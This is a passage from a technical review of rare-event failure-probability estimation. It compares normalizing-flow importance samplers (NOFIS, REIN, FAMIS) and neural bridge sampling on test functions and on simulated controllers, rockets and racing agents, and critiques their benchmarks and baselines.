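For a few test functions, a formula gives the exact failure probability. For example, if $x$ consists of two independent standard Gaussian variables and failure means that $x$ lies between 3.5 and 4.5 from the origin, the failure region is a ring with probability $e^{-3.5^2/2} - e^{-4.5^2/2} = 0.00215$. For most other functions, researchers estimate the probability using plain Monte Carlo with billions of samples, which is practical because evaluating each function takes little compute. These estimates have their own error. With $10^{10}$ samples and a failure probability of $3.5 \times 10^{-7}$, the estimate is based on about 3,500 failures and has a relative error of about 1.7%, so it can't be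 used to detect a much smaller bias in the method being tested.

A single estimate can also be right by luck, so testers repeat the whole procedure, including training, and compute the relative bias and the spread of the estimates. The relative bias is the average estimate minus the true value, divided by the true value. The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean. The spread can be small even when the bias is large, as the two-corner example showed.

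### One flow and a smoothed failure boundary

The simplest design trains a single flow directly on the final failure event. Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese (2023), in *A Flow-Based Generative Model for Rare-Event Simulation*, minimize the reverse KL divergence to a smoothed version of the failure distribution:

$$h(x) = p(x)\,\exp\big(-\alpha \max(f(x)-\gamma,\ 0)\big), \qquad \alpha = 100.$$

Inside the failure region, $h$ equals the nominal density. Outside the region, $h$ drops quickly below the nominal density. For a run that misses the threshold by 0.1, it is lower by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Each training step draws a batch of noise, maps it through the flow, evaluates the performance function on the results, and adjusts the network to lower the average of $\log q(x) - \log h(x)$. After training, new samples from the flow go into the ordinary weighted estimate.

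The first test is the event $x \ge 3$ for a standard Gaussian variable $x$, which the previous section used to compare two Gaussian proposals. The true probability is 0.0013499. The flow estimated 0.0013458 from 1,000 samples, an error of 0.3%. Its forward KL divergence was 0.035, a tenth of the value for the matched Gaussian. The variance of the weighted samples suggests that 376 runs would be enough for a 1% relative error, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs 7.4 million.

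Besides the 376 runs, the flow needed 30 million evaluations for training (30,000 steps on batches of 1,000), four times what plain Monte Carlo needs in total. The unit-variance Gaussian centred at 3 would need about 34,000 runs and no training. In the second test, failure occurs when the sum of two exponential variables reaches 10. The flow estimated the probability as 0.00049920, with a standard error of 0.40%, and the exact value is 0.00049940. Training the flow took a billion evaluations, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 125 million runs for the same precision.

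This drawback matters less if the aim is to see how a rare event happens, which was also a goal for Gibson and colleagues. In a network of five edges with random lengths, they trained a flow on the cases where the shortest route runs through the middle edge. The samples showed that in these cases the middle edge and exactly one of the two bottom edges are almost always short.

The largest test by Gibson and colleagues has up to 1,000 inputs. A particle takes random steps and must reach a screen 10 units away after passing through one of two slits. Its total displacement towards the screen has a standard deviation of only 1, so the probability of success is below $2 \times 10^{-23}$. After training, more than 90% of the generated paths succeeded, whether the test had 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs. But Gibson and colleagues report no probability estimate for this event, so the test doesn't show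 whether the method's estimates are biased. They also made the task easier by drawing the flow's noise from two Gaussians that they had placed by hand. Both pushed the particle towards the screen, one upwards and the other downwards.

### NOFIS: a chain of easier events

Without such a head start, training directly on a very rare event is difficult because the early samples all lie far from failure. Gao, Zhang and colleagues solve this in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* with a sequence of easier thresholds, much as the cross-entropy method does. They call their method normalizing flow assisted importance sampling (NOFIS).

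In one test, the input is again a standard Gaussian point in the plane, and failure means landing within 1 of either $(3.8, 3.8)$ or $(-3.8, -3.8)$. The performance function is the squared distance to the nearer centre, minus 1. The user sets the thresholds 26, 15, 8, 3 and 0, which shrink the two disks from a radius of 5.2 to 1. For the first threshold, the method trains eight coupling layers on a smoothed target of the same form as $h$, usually with a factor of 10 in place of 100. It then freezes those layers and adds eight more for the second threshold. The new layers start close to the identity map, so the samples begin where the previous round left them, and many already meet the next threshold. After five rounds the flow has 40 layers, and its output is the proposal.

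With $M$ thresholds, $E$ training rounds per threshold, $N$ samples per round and $N_{IS}$ samples for the final estimate, NOFIS evaluates the performance function

$$MEN + N_{IS}$$

times. On a limited budget, the two-disk test used $4 \times 20 \times 400 = 32{,}000$ evaluations for training and a few dozen for the estimate. The formula has no term for runs spent on choosing the thresholds. The user does this by hand, aiming to make each event about ten times rarer than the one before.

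Gao and colleagues ran NOFIS and six competitors on five formulas and five engineering models: two transistor circuits, an oscillator, an optical splitter and an image-recognition network with noise on its weights. Only the "cube" test has an exactly known failure probability. Failure in that test means that all six Gaussian inputs reach 1.8, which has probability $0.0359^6 = 2.15 \times 10^{-9}$. The other reference values come from plain Monte Carlo.

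The strongest competitor was subset simulation, which uses Markov chains to estimate the probability of passing from each nested event to the next and multiplies these probabilities. Another competitor was a cross-entropy method with Gaussian mixtures. The table gives the average error in powers of ten over 20 repetitions (four for the network), with the number of evaluations in brackets. An error of 0.3 means the estimate was off by a factor of about two.

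| Test | Inputs | Failure probability | NOFIS | Subset simulation | Cross-entropy, Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two disks | 2 | $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.11 (32,000) | 0.23 (42,000) | 0.25 (35,000) |
| Cube | 6 | $2.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.078 (197,500) | 0.096 (206,000) | 6.23 (227,000) |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.32 (7,000) | 0.40 (7,000) | 15.07 (8,400) |
| Levy | 20 | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.44 (48,200) | 0.53 (49,000) | 9.20 (56,000) |
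| Powell | 40 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.38 (7,000) | 5.80 (9,000) | 15.56 (7,900) |
| Amplifier circuit | 5 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.07 (45,000) | 0.08 (45,000) | 2.89 (48,000) |
| Oscillator | 6 | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.12 (31,000) | 0.13 (45,000) | 2.62 (43,000) |
| Charge pump circuit | 16 | $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.12 (35,000) | 0.15 (45,000) | 12.77 (43,000) |
| Optical splitter | 26 | $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.11 (32,500) | 0.18 (35,000) | 15.28 (43,000) |
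| Image network | 62 | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.61 (18,000) | 0.55 (20,000) | failed |

NOFIS had the lowest error in nine of the ten tests, usually with fewer evaluations. But in seven of those nine, its error differed from that of subset simulation by less than 0.1, which is a factor of about 1.2 in the estimated probability.

The cross-entropy results look much worse, but they may not be a fair measure of the method. Gao and colleagues count an estimate of zero as $10^{-20}$, so each zero on the Rosenbrock test contributes an error of 16.7. The cross-entropy method's average error of 15.07 is about what 18 zeros in 20 repetitions would produce. Plain Monte Carlo, which produces about three failures in 7,000 runs of this test, had an average error of 1.87. The cross-entropy method should normally beat plain Monte Carlo on a problem with ten inputs, so such a large error probably reflects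 unsuitable settings or degenerate weights. Gao and colleagues attribute it to high dimension, but the low-rank Gaussian mixtures described earlier in this report worked with 202 inputs. A later version of the work, *NOFIS* (2024), is written for chip designers.

### REIN: reliability of structures

Structural engineers also need to estimate the probability that a building fails when such failures are rare. Dasgupta and Johnson (2023), in *Learning Importance Sampling Distributions via Normalizing Flows to Estimate Rare-Event Failure Probabilities*, trained a flow to turn nominal inputs into samples from a nearly ideal proposal. They compared it with subset simulation and the cross-entropy method on problems with many inputs, several failure modes or failure probabilities as low as about $10^{-7}$. As the journal version, *REIN*, describes, training minimizes the reverse KL divergence between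 the flow and a target that starts as a modified form of the ideal proposal and changes step by step.

The journal version also applies the method to a 34-storey building and a cantilever tube. The model in such an application can still be a simple formula. For example, Papakonstantinou, Nikbakht and Eshra (2023), in *Hamiltonian MCMC methods for estimating rare events probabilities in high-dimensional problems*, also analyse a 34-storey building, with 102 random loads and stiffnesses. The sideways movement of its top floor is a sum of 34 fractions, one for each storey.

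### FAMIS: several Gaussians through one flow

FAMIS is the method by which Helal and Elvira train their mixture of flows. Each training round works as follows:

1. Draw 100 inputs from a defensive mixture, which combines the current proposal with a broad Cauchy distribution, and evaluate the performance function on each.
2. Multiply the nominal density by a smooth step, $1/(1+e^{\kappa(f(x)-u)})$, to get a temporary target, and flatten the target by raising it to a power below 1. Over the course of training, $u$ falls to the real threshold, the step becomes sharper and the flattening fades.
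3. Weight each input by the target density divided by the density that it was drawn from. Set each component's share of the mixture to the weighted share of inputs that it accounts for.
4. Adjust the flow and the Gaussians to lower the loss below, where $\pi$ is the temporary target, $q$ the learned mixture and $q_n$ its components.

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) - \lambda \sum_n \mathrm{JSD}(q_n\,\|\,q)$$

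The forward KL term rewards finding new failure modes, and the reverse term refines the fit around modes already found. To push the components apart, the last term subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. An invertible map leaves this divergence unchanged, so the term affects the Gaussians, not the flow.

After 700 rounds, FAMIS draws 2,000 new inputs from the learned mixture and computes the weighted estimate. The total number of evaluations is fixed in advance at $700 \times 100 + 2{,}000 = 72{,}000$. The final sample does not include the Cauchy component, so that component cannot limit the weights at this stage.

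Helal and Elvira first tested the method on shapes in the plane. For four of these shapes, the table compares the method's root-mean-square relative error over 100 repetitions with the error plain Monte Carlo would have with the same number of evaluations (72,000).

| Failure region | Failure probability | FAMIS | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two disks | $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.4% | 170% |
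| Ring | $2.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| Four petals | $3.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Four branches | $2.9 \times 10^{-2}$ | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The gain is very large for the two disks. For the petals and branches, failures are common enough that plain Monte Carlo would have been more accurate if it had used the 70,000 training evaluations. Gao and colleagues recommend NOFIS only for probabilities of about $10^{-4}$ or less.

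NOFIS was also tested on the two-disk function, so the two methods can be roughly compared. With 50 inputs per round instead of 100, FAMIS needs 37,000 evaluations and has an error of 1.7%. NOFIS used 32,000 evaluations, and its average error of 0.11 corresponds to about 29%. Part of the difference in error comes from the size of the final sample, which was a few dozen inputs in NOFIS and 2,000 in FAMIS. Helal and Elvira report an error of 0.2% with 1,000 inputs per round, but the test cannot confirm an error that small because their reference value has an uncertainty of 0.46%.

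They also tried a non-Gaussian nominal distribution with 40 correlated inputs that follow Gumbel distributions, a skewed type often used for extremes. The true probability was $4.60 \times 10^{-6}$, and the estimates averaged $4.49 \times 10^{-6}$ with a spread of 12.3%. They did not test any competing method on this problem.

### The benchmark with up to 300 inputs

The main high-dimensional comparison uses $d$ independent standard Gaussian inputs and the function

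$$f(x) = 4 - \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i + 2.5\,(x_1-x_2-x_3)^2 + (x_4-x_5-x_6)^4 + (x_7-x_8-x_9)^8,$$

with failure at $f(x) \le 0$. Helal and Elvira ran each method 100 times and obtained these spreads:

| Inputs | Reference probability | FAMIS | REIN | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3.43 \times 10^{-7}$ | 6.0% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
| 200 | $3.55 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10.3% | 15.5% | 25.0% |
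| 300 | $3.71 \times 10^{-7}$ | 13.0% | 12.8% | 25.5% |

None of the methods shows a clear bias. The average estimates lie within about 5% of the reference, and no difference exceeds twice its standard error once the uncertainty of the reference is included. FAMIS has half the spread of REIN at 100 inputs, but its spread is no smaller at 300. Since the final estimate uses 2,000 samples, the formula from the previous section converts the spread into a chi-square divergence. This divergence rises from about 7 at 100 inputs to 34 at 300, so the learned proposal gets worse as inputs are added.

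Helal and Elvira do not list how many evaluations the competitors used on this function, but they gave subset simulation 50,000 samples per level. If each level lowers the probability by the usual factor of ten, the total is roughly 300,000 evaluations, four times the FAMIS budget. Subset simulation does far worse with fewer evaluations. Papakonstantinou and colleagues tested three versions of it on a close variant of the function with 100 inputs and a failure probability of $8 \times 10^{-7}$. With 13,000 to 14,000 evaluations, the three versions had spreads of 225% to 327%.

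On the same variant, their own method had a spread of 22% with 7,900 evaluations. If the spread shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of evaluations, 72,000 evaluations would bring it to about 7%, close to the FAMIS result. The method uses no neural network. It explores the region around failure with Markov chains guided by the gradient of $f$, then corrects the result with a roughly fitted Gaussian mixture, for which a single component can be enough.

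The benchmark is also easier than its 300 inputs suggest. The function depends on $x$ only through four weighted sums: the sum of all inputs and the three differences in brackets. The ideal proposal matches the nominal distribution in every direction that leaves these sums unchanged. Every term of $f$ is convex, so the failure region is convex, without bends or separate modes. A single Gaussian works best for this kind of region.

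A direct calculation confirms this. The calculation uses a Gaussian proposal centred about 4 units out in the direction in which all inputs rise together. The Gaussian is narrow along the three differences, where it has the variances of the failure distribution, and nominal in all other directions. For large $d$ its chi-square divergence is about 6, which gives a relative error of 5 to 6% with 2,000 runs, about as good as the best flow result in the table. Choosing this Gaussian required looking at the formula, so the comparison is not fair, but it shows that the simple family contains a proposal as good as the trained flows. Helal and Elvira did not run a cross-entropy baseline, which could have shown whether an adaptive method finds such a proposal within 70,000 evaluations.

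### Evaluations, gradients and competitors

The four methods differ in what they require and in how their inventors tested them.

| Method | Cross-entropy baseline | Training evaluations counted | Gradients of the performance function | Who ran the competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | No, only plain Monte Carlo | No | Needed | Gibson and colleagues |
| NOFIS | Yes | Yes | Needed for the loss as written | Gao and colleagues |
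| REIN | Yes | Yes, in a test by Helal and Elvira | Needed in the usual form of the loss | Dasgupta and Johnson |
| FAMIS | No | Yes | Not needed | Helal and Elvira |

In each case, the people who ran the competing methods had a new method of their own to promote. Gao and colleagues gave the competing methods similar budgets, and gave subset simulation the same nested events as NOFIS. Helal and Elvira write that they tuned all methods carefully for each example and ran REIN with the settings its inventors recommend. This is reasonable practice, but people usually know their own method best, and the cross-entropy results in the NOFIS table show how badly a baseline can do.

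These flows need gradients because of how they minimize the reverse KL divergence. Each training sample is an output of the flow, so it moves whenever the network changes. The training algorithm needs the derivative of the performance function at the sample to determine which change lowers the loss. *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap meets Differentiable Particle Physics* (2024) states that the target must be differentiable and mentions a workaround that maps the samples back through the flow.

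Gao and colleagues describe the performance function as a black box and count only its evaluations. If the derivatives had to come from finite differences, every training sample in the optical splitter test would need another 26 evaluations, one for each input, raising the number of training evaluations from 22,500 to about 600,000. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient-based method would no longer be competitive with subset simulation if the gradients had to be computed numerically.

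FAMIS does not need derivatives of the performance function because it keeps the samples fixed while it updates the network. The update changes only the density that the flow gives to each sample, which can be computed without the performance function. Lorek and colleagues also keep the samples fixed, but they first fit a Gaussian mixture, then draw samples from it and use their weights to train a flow that starts from the mixture. The mixture also gives engineers a simple proposal to compare the flow with.

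### How a simulator differs from a formula

Gradients are easy to get for all the formulas above, but not for most driving or flight simulators. Whether a simulated car brakes can depend on whether a detector fires, so a small change in the input can make the performance function jump. The derivative on either side of the jump can't be used to detect it. FAMIS can still run on such a simulator, but its smooth step relies on inputs with a slightly lower value of $f$ being a useful guide to failure. This is mostly true for the test functions, but may not be true when $f$ is the smallest distance between two cars, since cars pass close to each other in ordinary traffic without danger.

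The number of inputs is also a poor measure of difficulty. The benchmark with 300 inputs has only four directions that matter. A flight simulator receives its 1,200 sensor errors in sequence, and the effect of each depends on how the autopilot reacted to the earlier ones. Nobody knows in advance how many combinations of errors lead to a crash, or whether they form one failure mode or several. For the test functions, Helal and Elvira had already drawn the failure region, so they could choose the number of Gaussians to suit it.

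Finally, the reference value for the failure probability is missing, because it would take too long to compute. If one simulation takes a second on one processor core, the 72,000 evaluations of FAMIS take 20 hours, which is feasible, but the $10^{10}$ runs that Helal and Elvira used to check the answer would take 317 years.

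## Neural bridge sampling on simulated controllers, rockets and racing agents

Some simulators are fast enough to get reference values by plain Monte Carlo. Sinha and colleagues used 50 million runs for a small car and two landing rockets, and 2 million for two racing agents. They checked the estimates from their own method, neural bridge sampling, against these values. The method uses normalizing flows only to change coordinates, not as the proposal.

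### From nominal behaviour to failure in stages

The method takes a population of samples through a sequence of distributions. Stage $k$ has the unnormalized density

$$\rho_k(x) = p(x)\,e^{-\beta_k d(x)}, \qquad d(x) = \max(f(x)-\gamma,\ 0).$$

$d(x)$ is the margin by which a run avoided failure, and it is zero for every failing run. The exponential factor penalizes harmless inputs without excluding them. Gibson and colleagues trained their flow on a target of the same form, with the penalty strength fixed at 100. In neural bridge sampling, the strength $\beta_k$ starts at zero, which gives the nominal distribution, and grows from stage to stage.

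Let $Z_k$ be the total mass of $\rho_k$, so that $Z_0 = 1$. Inside the failure region $\rho_K$ equals $p$, and therefore

$$P = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}\cdot\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}\cdots\frac{Z_K}{Z_{K-1}}\cdot S_K,$$

where $S_K$ is the probability of failure under the last distribution. None of the factors is very small, so a thousand samples per stage can estimate each one, even if the product is one in a million. Multilevel splitting, an older method, uses the same kind of product with hard thresholds in place of the soft barrier. A hard threshold is flat on both sides and gives no hint of the direction in which failure lies. The soft barrier has a slope, so the method can use the gradient of the performance function.

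The algorithm chooses the strengths automatically. After each stage, it estimates the next ratio $Z_{k+1}/Z_k$ from the current samples for different values of $\beta$, and takes the largest $\beta$ that keeps the ratio at or above 0.3. This needs no new simulations, because the value of $f$ at each sample is already known. A second condition limits the share of failures in the next stage, and the algorithm stops when the population reaches that limit.

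In the two-corner example, the first strength is about 0.4. An input at the origin, 3 units from failure, then keeps 30% of its density, and an input 1 unit from failure keeps 67%. The strength rises to about 5 after eight stages, when 6% of the samples fail, and to about 17 after ten stages, when 62% fail.

To move to the next stage, the algorithm first resamples the current population with replacement, drawing each sample with probability proportional to $e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)\,d(x)}$. Samples near failure appear several times in the new population, and distant ones mostly disappear.

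The algorithm then separates the duplicates with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats each sample as a ball that gets a random push and rolls briefly over a surface of height $-\log\rho_{k+1}$. The gradient of $\log p$ keeps the ball among plausible inputs, and the gradient of $f$ pulls it towards failure. An accept-or-reject test after each move corrects for numerical error.

### Estimating one ratio from two populations

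One could estimate $Z_k/Z_{k-1}$ by averaging $e^{-(\beta_k-\beta_{k-1})\,d(x)}$ over the samples from stage $k-1$. This is ordinary importance sampling, and it is imprecise when few of those samples lie where stage $k$ has its mass. Bridge sampling uses the samples from both stages and compares each with a density in between. Sinha and colleagues take the geometric mean $\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}\,\rho_k}$, which here is simply a barrier of intermediate strength. The estimate becomes

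$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} \approx \frac{\sum_i \exp\big(-\tfrac12(\beta_k-\beta_{k-1})\,d(x_i^{k-1})\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(+\tfrac12(\beta_k-\beta_{k-1})\,d(x_i^{k})\big)},$$

where $x_i^{k-1}$ and $x_i^k$ are the samples from the two stages.

The precision depends on how much the two distributions overlap. With $\pi_k = \rho_k/Z_k$ for the normalized density, the overlap is

$$G = \int \sqrt{\pi_{k-1}(x)\,\pi_k(x)}\;dx,$$

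which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no common region. For $N$ independent samples per stage, the relative mean-square error of one ratio is about $2(1/G^2 - 1)/N$. More stages would increase the overlap between neighbours, but each stage costs simulations.

### What the flow changes

An invertible change of coordinates leaves $Z_k$ unchanged, so the two stages can use different coordinates. Two Gaussians of equal width whose centres are three standard deviations apart have an overlap of 0.32, which gives an error of about $17/N$. If we subtract each population's own mean, the two distributions coincide, the overlap is 1 and the error vanishes. Statisticians call this warping, and a shift or a rescaling is enough for simple shapes.

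Neural bridge sampling does the same with flows. After each stage it trains a masked autoregressive flow $W_k$ that maps the current samples to an approximately standard Gaussian, $y = W_k(x)$. If $V_k$ is the inverse of $W_k$, the density of stage $k$ in the new coordinates is $\rho_k(V_k(y))\,|\det J_{V_k}(y)|$, which replaces $\rho_k(x)$ in the bridge estimate. If the flows are accurate, the transformed stages are all close to the same Gaussian and overlap almost completely.

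The flow also helps the Hamiltonian moves, which work badly when the region of interest is thin or sharply bent, because a step that suits one direction is too long for another. The region is rounder in the flow's coordinates. Apart from the barrier's effect, each move there is a rotation from $y$ to $y\cos\epsilon + v\sin\epsilon$, where $v$ is the random push and $\epsilon$ the step size. The algorithm makes each new stage's moves using the flow from the previous stage.

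Unlike the flows in the previous section, these flows need no simulations for training, because each is fit by maximum likelihood to existing samples. Sinha and colleagues mention reusing the flows as importance samplers as a side benefit, but they report no experiment on it.

The estimate of the ratio can be biased when there are few samples, because the algorithm trains each flow on the same thousand samples that it then uses for the estimate. An overfitted flow fits these samples better than it fits the distribution they came from. The bias disappears only as the number of samples grows.

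### Error and cost

Sinha and colleagues prove that, for large $N$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\hat P}{P}-1\right)^2\right] \le \frac{2KD}{N},$$

where $K$ is the number of stages and $D$ is at least 1 and at least as large as every $1/G^2$. The proof assumes that the Hamiltonian moves mix perfectly, so that the samples of each stage are independent draws from its distribution. For the version with flows, it also assumes that training finds the best possible flow, which they concede is hard to guarantee for a deep network.

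Because each stage lowers the mass by a factor of 0.3, $K$ is about $\log P/\log 0.3$, or 11 for the two corners. With $T$ Hamiltonian moves per stage, the number of simulations is

$$N(1+KT) \ \text{ without warping}, \qquad N(1+KT)+2KN \ \text{ with warping}.$$

Warping requires two extra simulations per sample at each stage, because the algorithm must run the simulator at the points where each flow places the other stage's samples. In the experiments, the unwarped method made ten moves per stage and the warped method made eight, so both used the same total number of simulations, which was 111,000 for the two corners with $N = 1{,}000$.

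Both the error bound and the amount of computation grow in proportion to $K$, so their product grows with $(\log P)^2$. For plain Monte Carlo, the product grows with $1/P$. If the failure probability falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$, neural bridge sampling needs about 4 times as much computation to reach the same precision, and plain Monte Carlo needs 10,000 times as much.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Sinha and colleagues' paper asked how tight the bound is and how it compares with the measured errors. We can work this out for the simple two-corner example if we assume the algorithm stops when 90% of the samples fail. Without warping, the worst pair of neighbouring stages has $1/G^2 \approx 2$, so the bound on the mean-square error is 0.043. The longer formula behind the bound gives about 0.006. The measured error of the unwarped method was 0.051, more than eight times the formula's value.

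The likely reason is that the moves did not mix well. *Accelerated Risk Assessment And Domain Adaptation For Autonomous Vehicles* (O'Kelly, 2021) lists an unwarped error of only 0.0098 for the same function at a failure probability of $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$, so the poor mixing seems to begin in the last stages, where the barrier is steepest. With warping, the measured error was 0.0051. The bound cannot fall below $2K/N = 0.022$ even with perfect overlap, so it is of little use for judging how good the flows were.

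### The simulated systems

Besides the two corners, the tests cover three kinds of system.

MountainCar is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. Other researchers had formally proved that, with a particular neural network controller, the car earns a reward above 90 whenever it starts at rest within a given range of positions. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random initial velocity with a standard deviation of 0.01 and counted a reward of 90 or less as a failure. The controller then failed with probability $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The failure region is very irregular, even though there are only two inputs, position and velocity.

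The rocket has to land on a pad with a radius of 15 metres in gusty wind. Five random numbers per second describe the wind over 20 seconds, giving 100 inputs. The two designs differ in their booster thrusters, which can deliver 15% of the main engine's thrust in Rocket1 and 10% in Rocket2. More booster thrust makes landing safer but reduces the payload. The engineer wants to know whether each design fails less than once in 100,000 landings.

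The third system is a video game in which an agent drives around a random track, using only the picture on the screen. Twelve checkpoints, each with an angle and a radius, define the track, so there are 24 inputs. Sinha and colleagues compared two agents with nearly the same average reward, 903 for AttentionAgentRacer and 899 for WorldModelRacer. A reward of 150 or less counts as a failure. One simulation takes up to a minute.

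They ran every method ten times on each problem. The main text gives a budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations per run, and the appendix lists the actual numbers, from 71,000 for Rocket2 to 111,000 for the two corners. They tuned most settings on the two corners and kept them for the other problems. The table shows the relative mean-square errors. The errors in the fifth column are calculated from the formula $(1-P)/(NP)$ for the same number of simulations, rather than measured.

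| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo, measured | Plain Monte Carlo, by formula | Multilevel splitting | Bridge sampling without flows | Bridge sampling with flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 2 | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.1821 | 2.50 | 0.0162 | 0.0514 | 0.0051 |
| MountainCar | 2 | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.2410 | 0.62 | 0.5424 | 0.3856 | 0.0945 |
| Rocket1 | 100 | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.1039 | 0.48 | 0.0325 | 0.0129 | 0.0102 |
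| Rocket2 | 100 | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.0865 | 0.06 | 0.0151 | 0.0323 | 0.0078 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 24 | about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.0866 | 0.44 | 1.0211 | 0.9030 | 0.2285 |
| WorldModelRacer | 24 | about $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.9508 | 1.04 | 0.8177 | 0.7837 | 0.1218 |

The square root of each number is a typical relative error for a single run. With flows, this error is 7% on the two corners, 10% on Rocket1, 31% on MountainCar and 48% on AttentionAgentRacer.

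### Where warping helped

The version with flows had the lowest error on all six problems. Warping with flows lowered the mean-square error by a factor of 10 on the two corners, 6.4 on WorldModelRacer, about 4 on MountainCar, Rocket2 and AttentionAgentRacer, and only 1.3 on Rocket1.

Ten trials are too few to measure these factors well. If two methods are equally accurate and their errors are normally distributed, ten trials of each will still show a ratio above 3.7 or below 0.27 one time in twenty. The factors of about 4 are close to what chance could produce on a single problem, although the same method would rarely come out ahead six times out of six by chance. The rocket results also suggest a lot of noise, because warping seems to help one rocket greatly and the other hardly at all, even though they face the same winds and differ only in thrust.

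The true error of plain Monte Carlo is known from a formula, and the measured errors range from 0.4 to 2.5 times that value, which shows how noisy the measurements are. This noise affects the comparison on MountainCar, where Sinha and colleagues conclude that multilevel splitting and the unwarped method do worse than plain Monte Carlo. The two methods' measured errors, 0.54 and 0.39, are above the 0.24 measured for plain Monte Carlo but below the 0.62 that it should have on average. Both methods are probably slightly better than plain Monte Carlo, and the gain from the full method is closer to a factor of 6.6 than to the measured 2.6.

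For AttentionAgentRacer, the correction is in the opposite direction. The formula gives 0.44 for plain Monte Carlo, so neural bridge sampling improves on it by a factor of about 2, and the other two methods seem to do worse than plain Monte Carlo. The gain is much larger on Rocket1, where it is a factor of 47, and largest on the two corners, where it is a factor of 490.

With 91,000 plain simulations of Rocket1, an engineer would see about two failures, too few to tell whether the failure probability is above or below $10^{-5}$. A typical error of 10% around $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ is small enough to show that it is above, and the engineer can enlarge the pad or design a better rocket. The failing samples also show that gusts at high and medium altitude dominate the failures. Rocket2's failures are more alike than Rocket1's, although Rocket2 fails ten times as often.

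The racing agents are harder to tell apart. Sinha and colleagues find WorldModelRacer clearly safer at extreme failures, and the reference values support this. But with typical errors of 48% and 35%, one run per agent would often be too imprecise to rank them. Averaging all ten runs makes the difference clear, but takes about a million simulations per agent.

### Missing baselines, gradients and an objection to the sampler

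No experiment in the main text or appendix includes the cross-entropy method or any other fitted parametric proposal. The experiments show that flows improve bridge sampling, but not whether the whole method is better than a mixture of Gaussians. This gap is serious for the rockets, where gusts at particular altitudes cause most failures and a Gaussian shifted towards those gusts might do well.

On the two racing problems alone, Sinha and colleagues report only the variance of the estimates and leave out the bias, because the reference values are imprecise. The 2 million reference runs contain only about 50 failures of AttentionAgentRacer and 19 of WorldModelRacer, which gives relative errors of roughly 14% and 23%. A method that always returned the same wrong answer would have zero variance, so these results don't test for possible bias from overfitted flows on the problems with the most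 complicated simulator.

Neural bridge sampling also needs the gradient of the performance function. The racing game renders images and doesn't easily provide one, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to the latest thousand simulations and used its gradient instead. A poor gradient makes the Hamiltonian moves less efficient but doesn't change the distribution they converge to, as long as the accept-or-reject test uses the real simulator.

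O'Kelly, one of the inventors, explained in VentureBeat's *AI researchers devise failure detection method for safety-critical machine learning* that a company could keep its system secret and return only a score for each test. The tester would then have to use such a fitted model, because scores alone don't provide gradients. All the results also assume that the nominal distribution is known.

One NeurIPS reviewer objected to the sampler because the barrier has a kink at the failure threshold, where its slope jumps to zero, while the usual theory of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo assumes a smooth surface. After reading a reply from Sinha and colleagues, the reviewer raised the paper's score but still wrote, "Please don't deploy this algorithm on any safety critical procedures." The meta-reviewer asked Sinha and colleagues to show, by analysis or experiment, that the algorithm is valid.

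In the appendix they reply that a sample lands exactly on the kink with probability zero, and that the accept-or-reject test makes the chain converge to the right distribution anyway. This defence is sound in the limit of many moves, but the experiments use only eight per stage. The two-corner test is better evidence, because its exact answer is known and a typical error of 7% rules out a large bias.

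### Later uses and related methods

O'Kelly's thesis applies bridge sampling without normalizing flows to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. OpenPilot drives on a simulated kilometre of highway with five other vehicles, whose positions, speeds and driving styles vary between runs, as does the weather. A run fails if the time to collision becomes too short, which has a probability of about $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$. The relative mean-square error was 0.88 for bridge sampling, 0.93 for multilevel splitting and 1.96 for plain Monte Carlo.

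These results are weak evidence for the method. The difference between 0.88 and 0.93 is far too small to be meaningful after ten trials, and the reference value comes from 150,000 simulations with about 21 failures. The thesis gives a budget of at least 50,000 simulations per run, but the experiment probably used far fewer, because plain Monte Carlo should have an error of 0.14 or less with that many. O'Kelly also reports that bridge sampling found four distinct failure modes without the number being specified in advance, and contrasts this with the cross-entropy method used earlier in the thesis. Multilevel splitting also found them, so finding them did not require flows or gradients.

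Later researchers have tended to compare their methods with baselines other than neural bridge sampling. Delecki and colleagues, for example, tested their state-dependent proposals against plain Monte Carlo, the cross-entropy method and a proposal trained by reinforcement learning.

In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) use a similar exponential barrier without flows or gradients. They first find a likely failure by reinforcement learning, then start a simple Markov chain from it. They estimate $\log P$ by path sampling, which draws the barrier strength at random many times and averages the results instead of multiplying ratios between successive stages.

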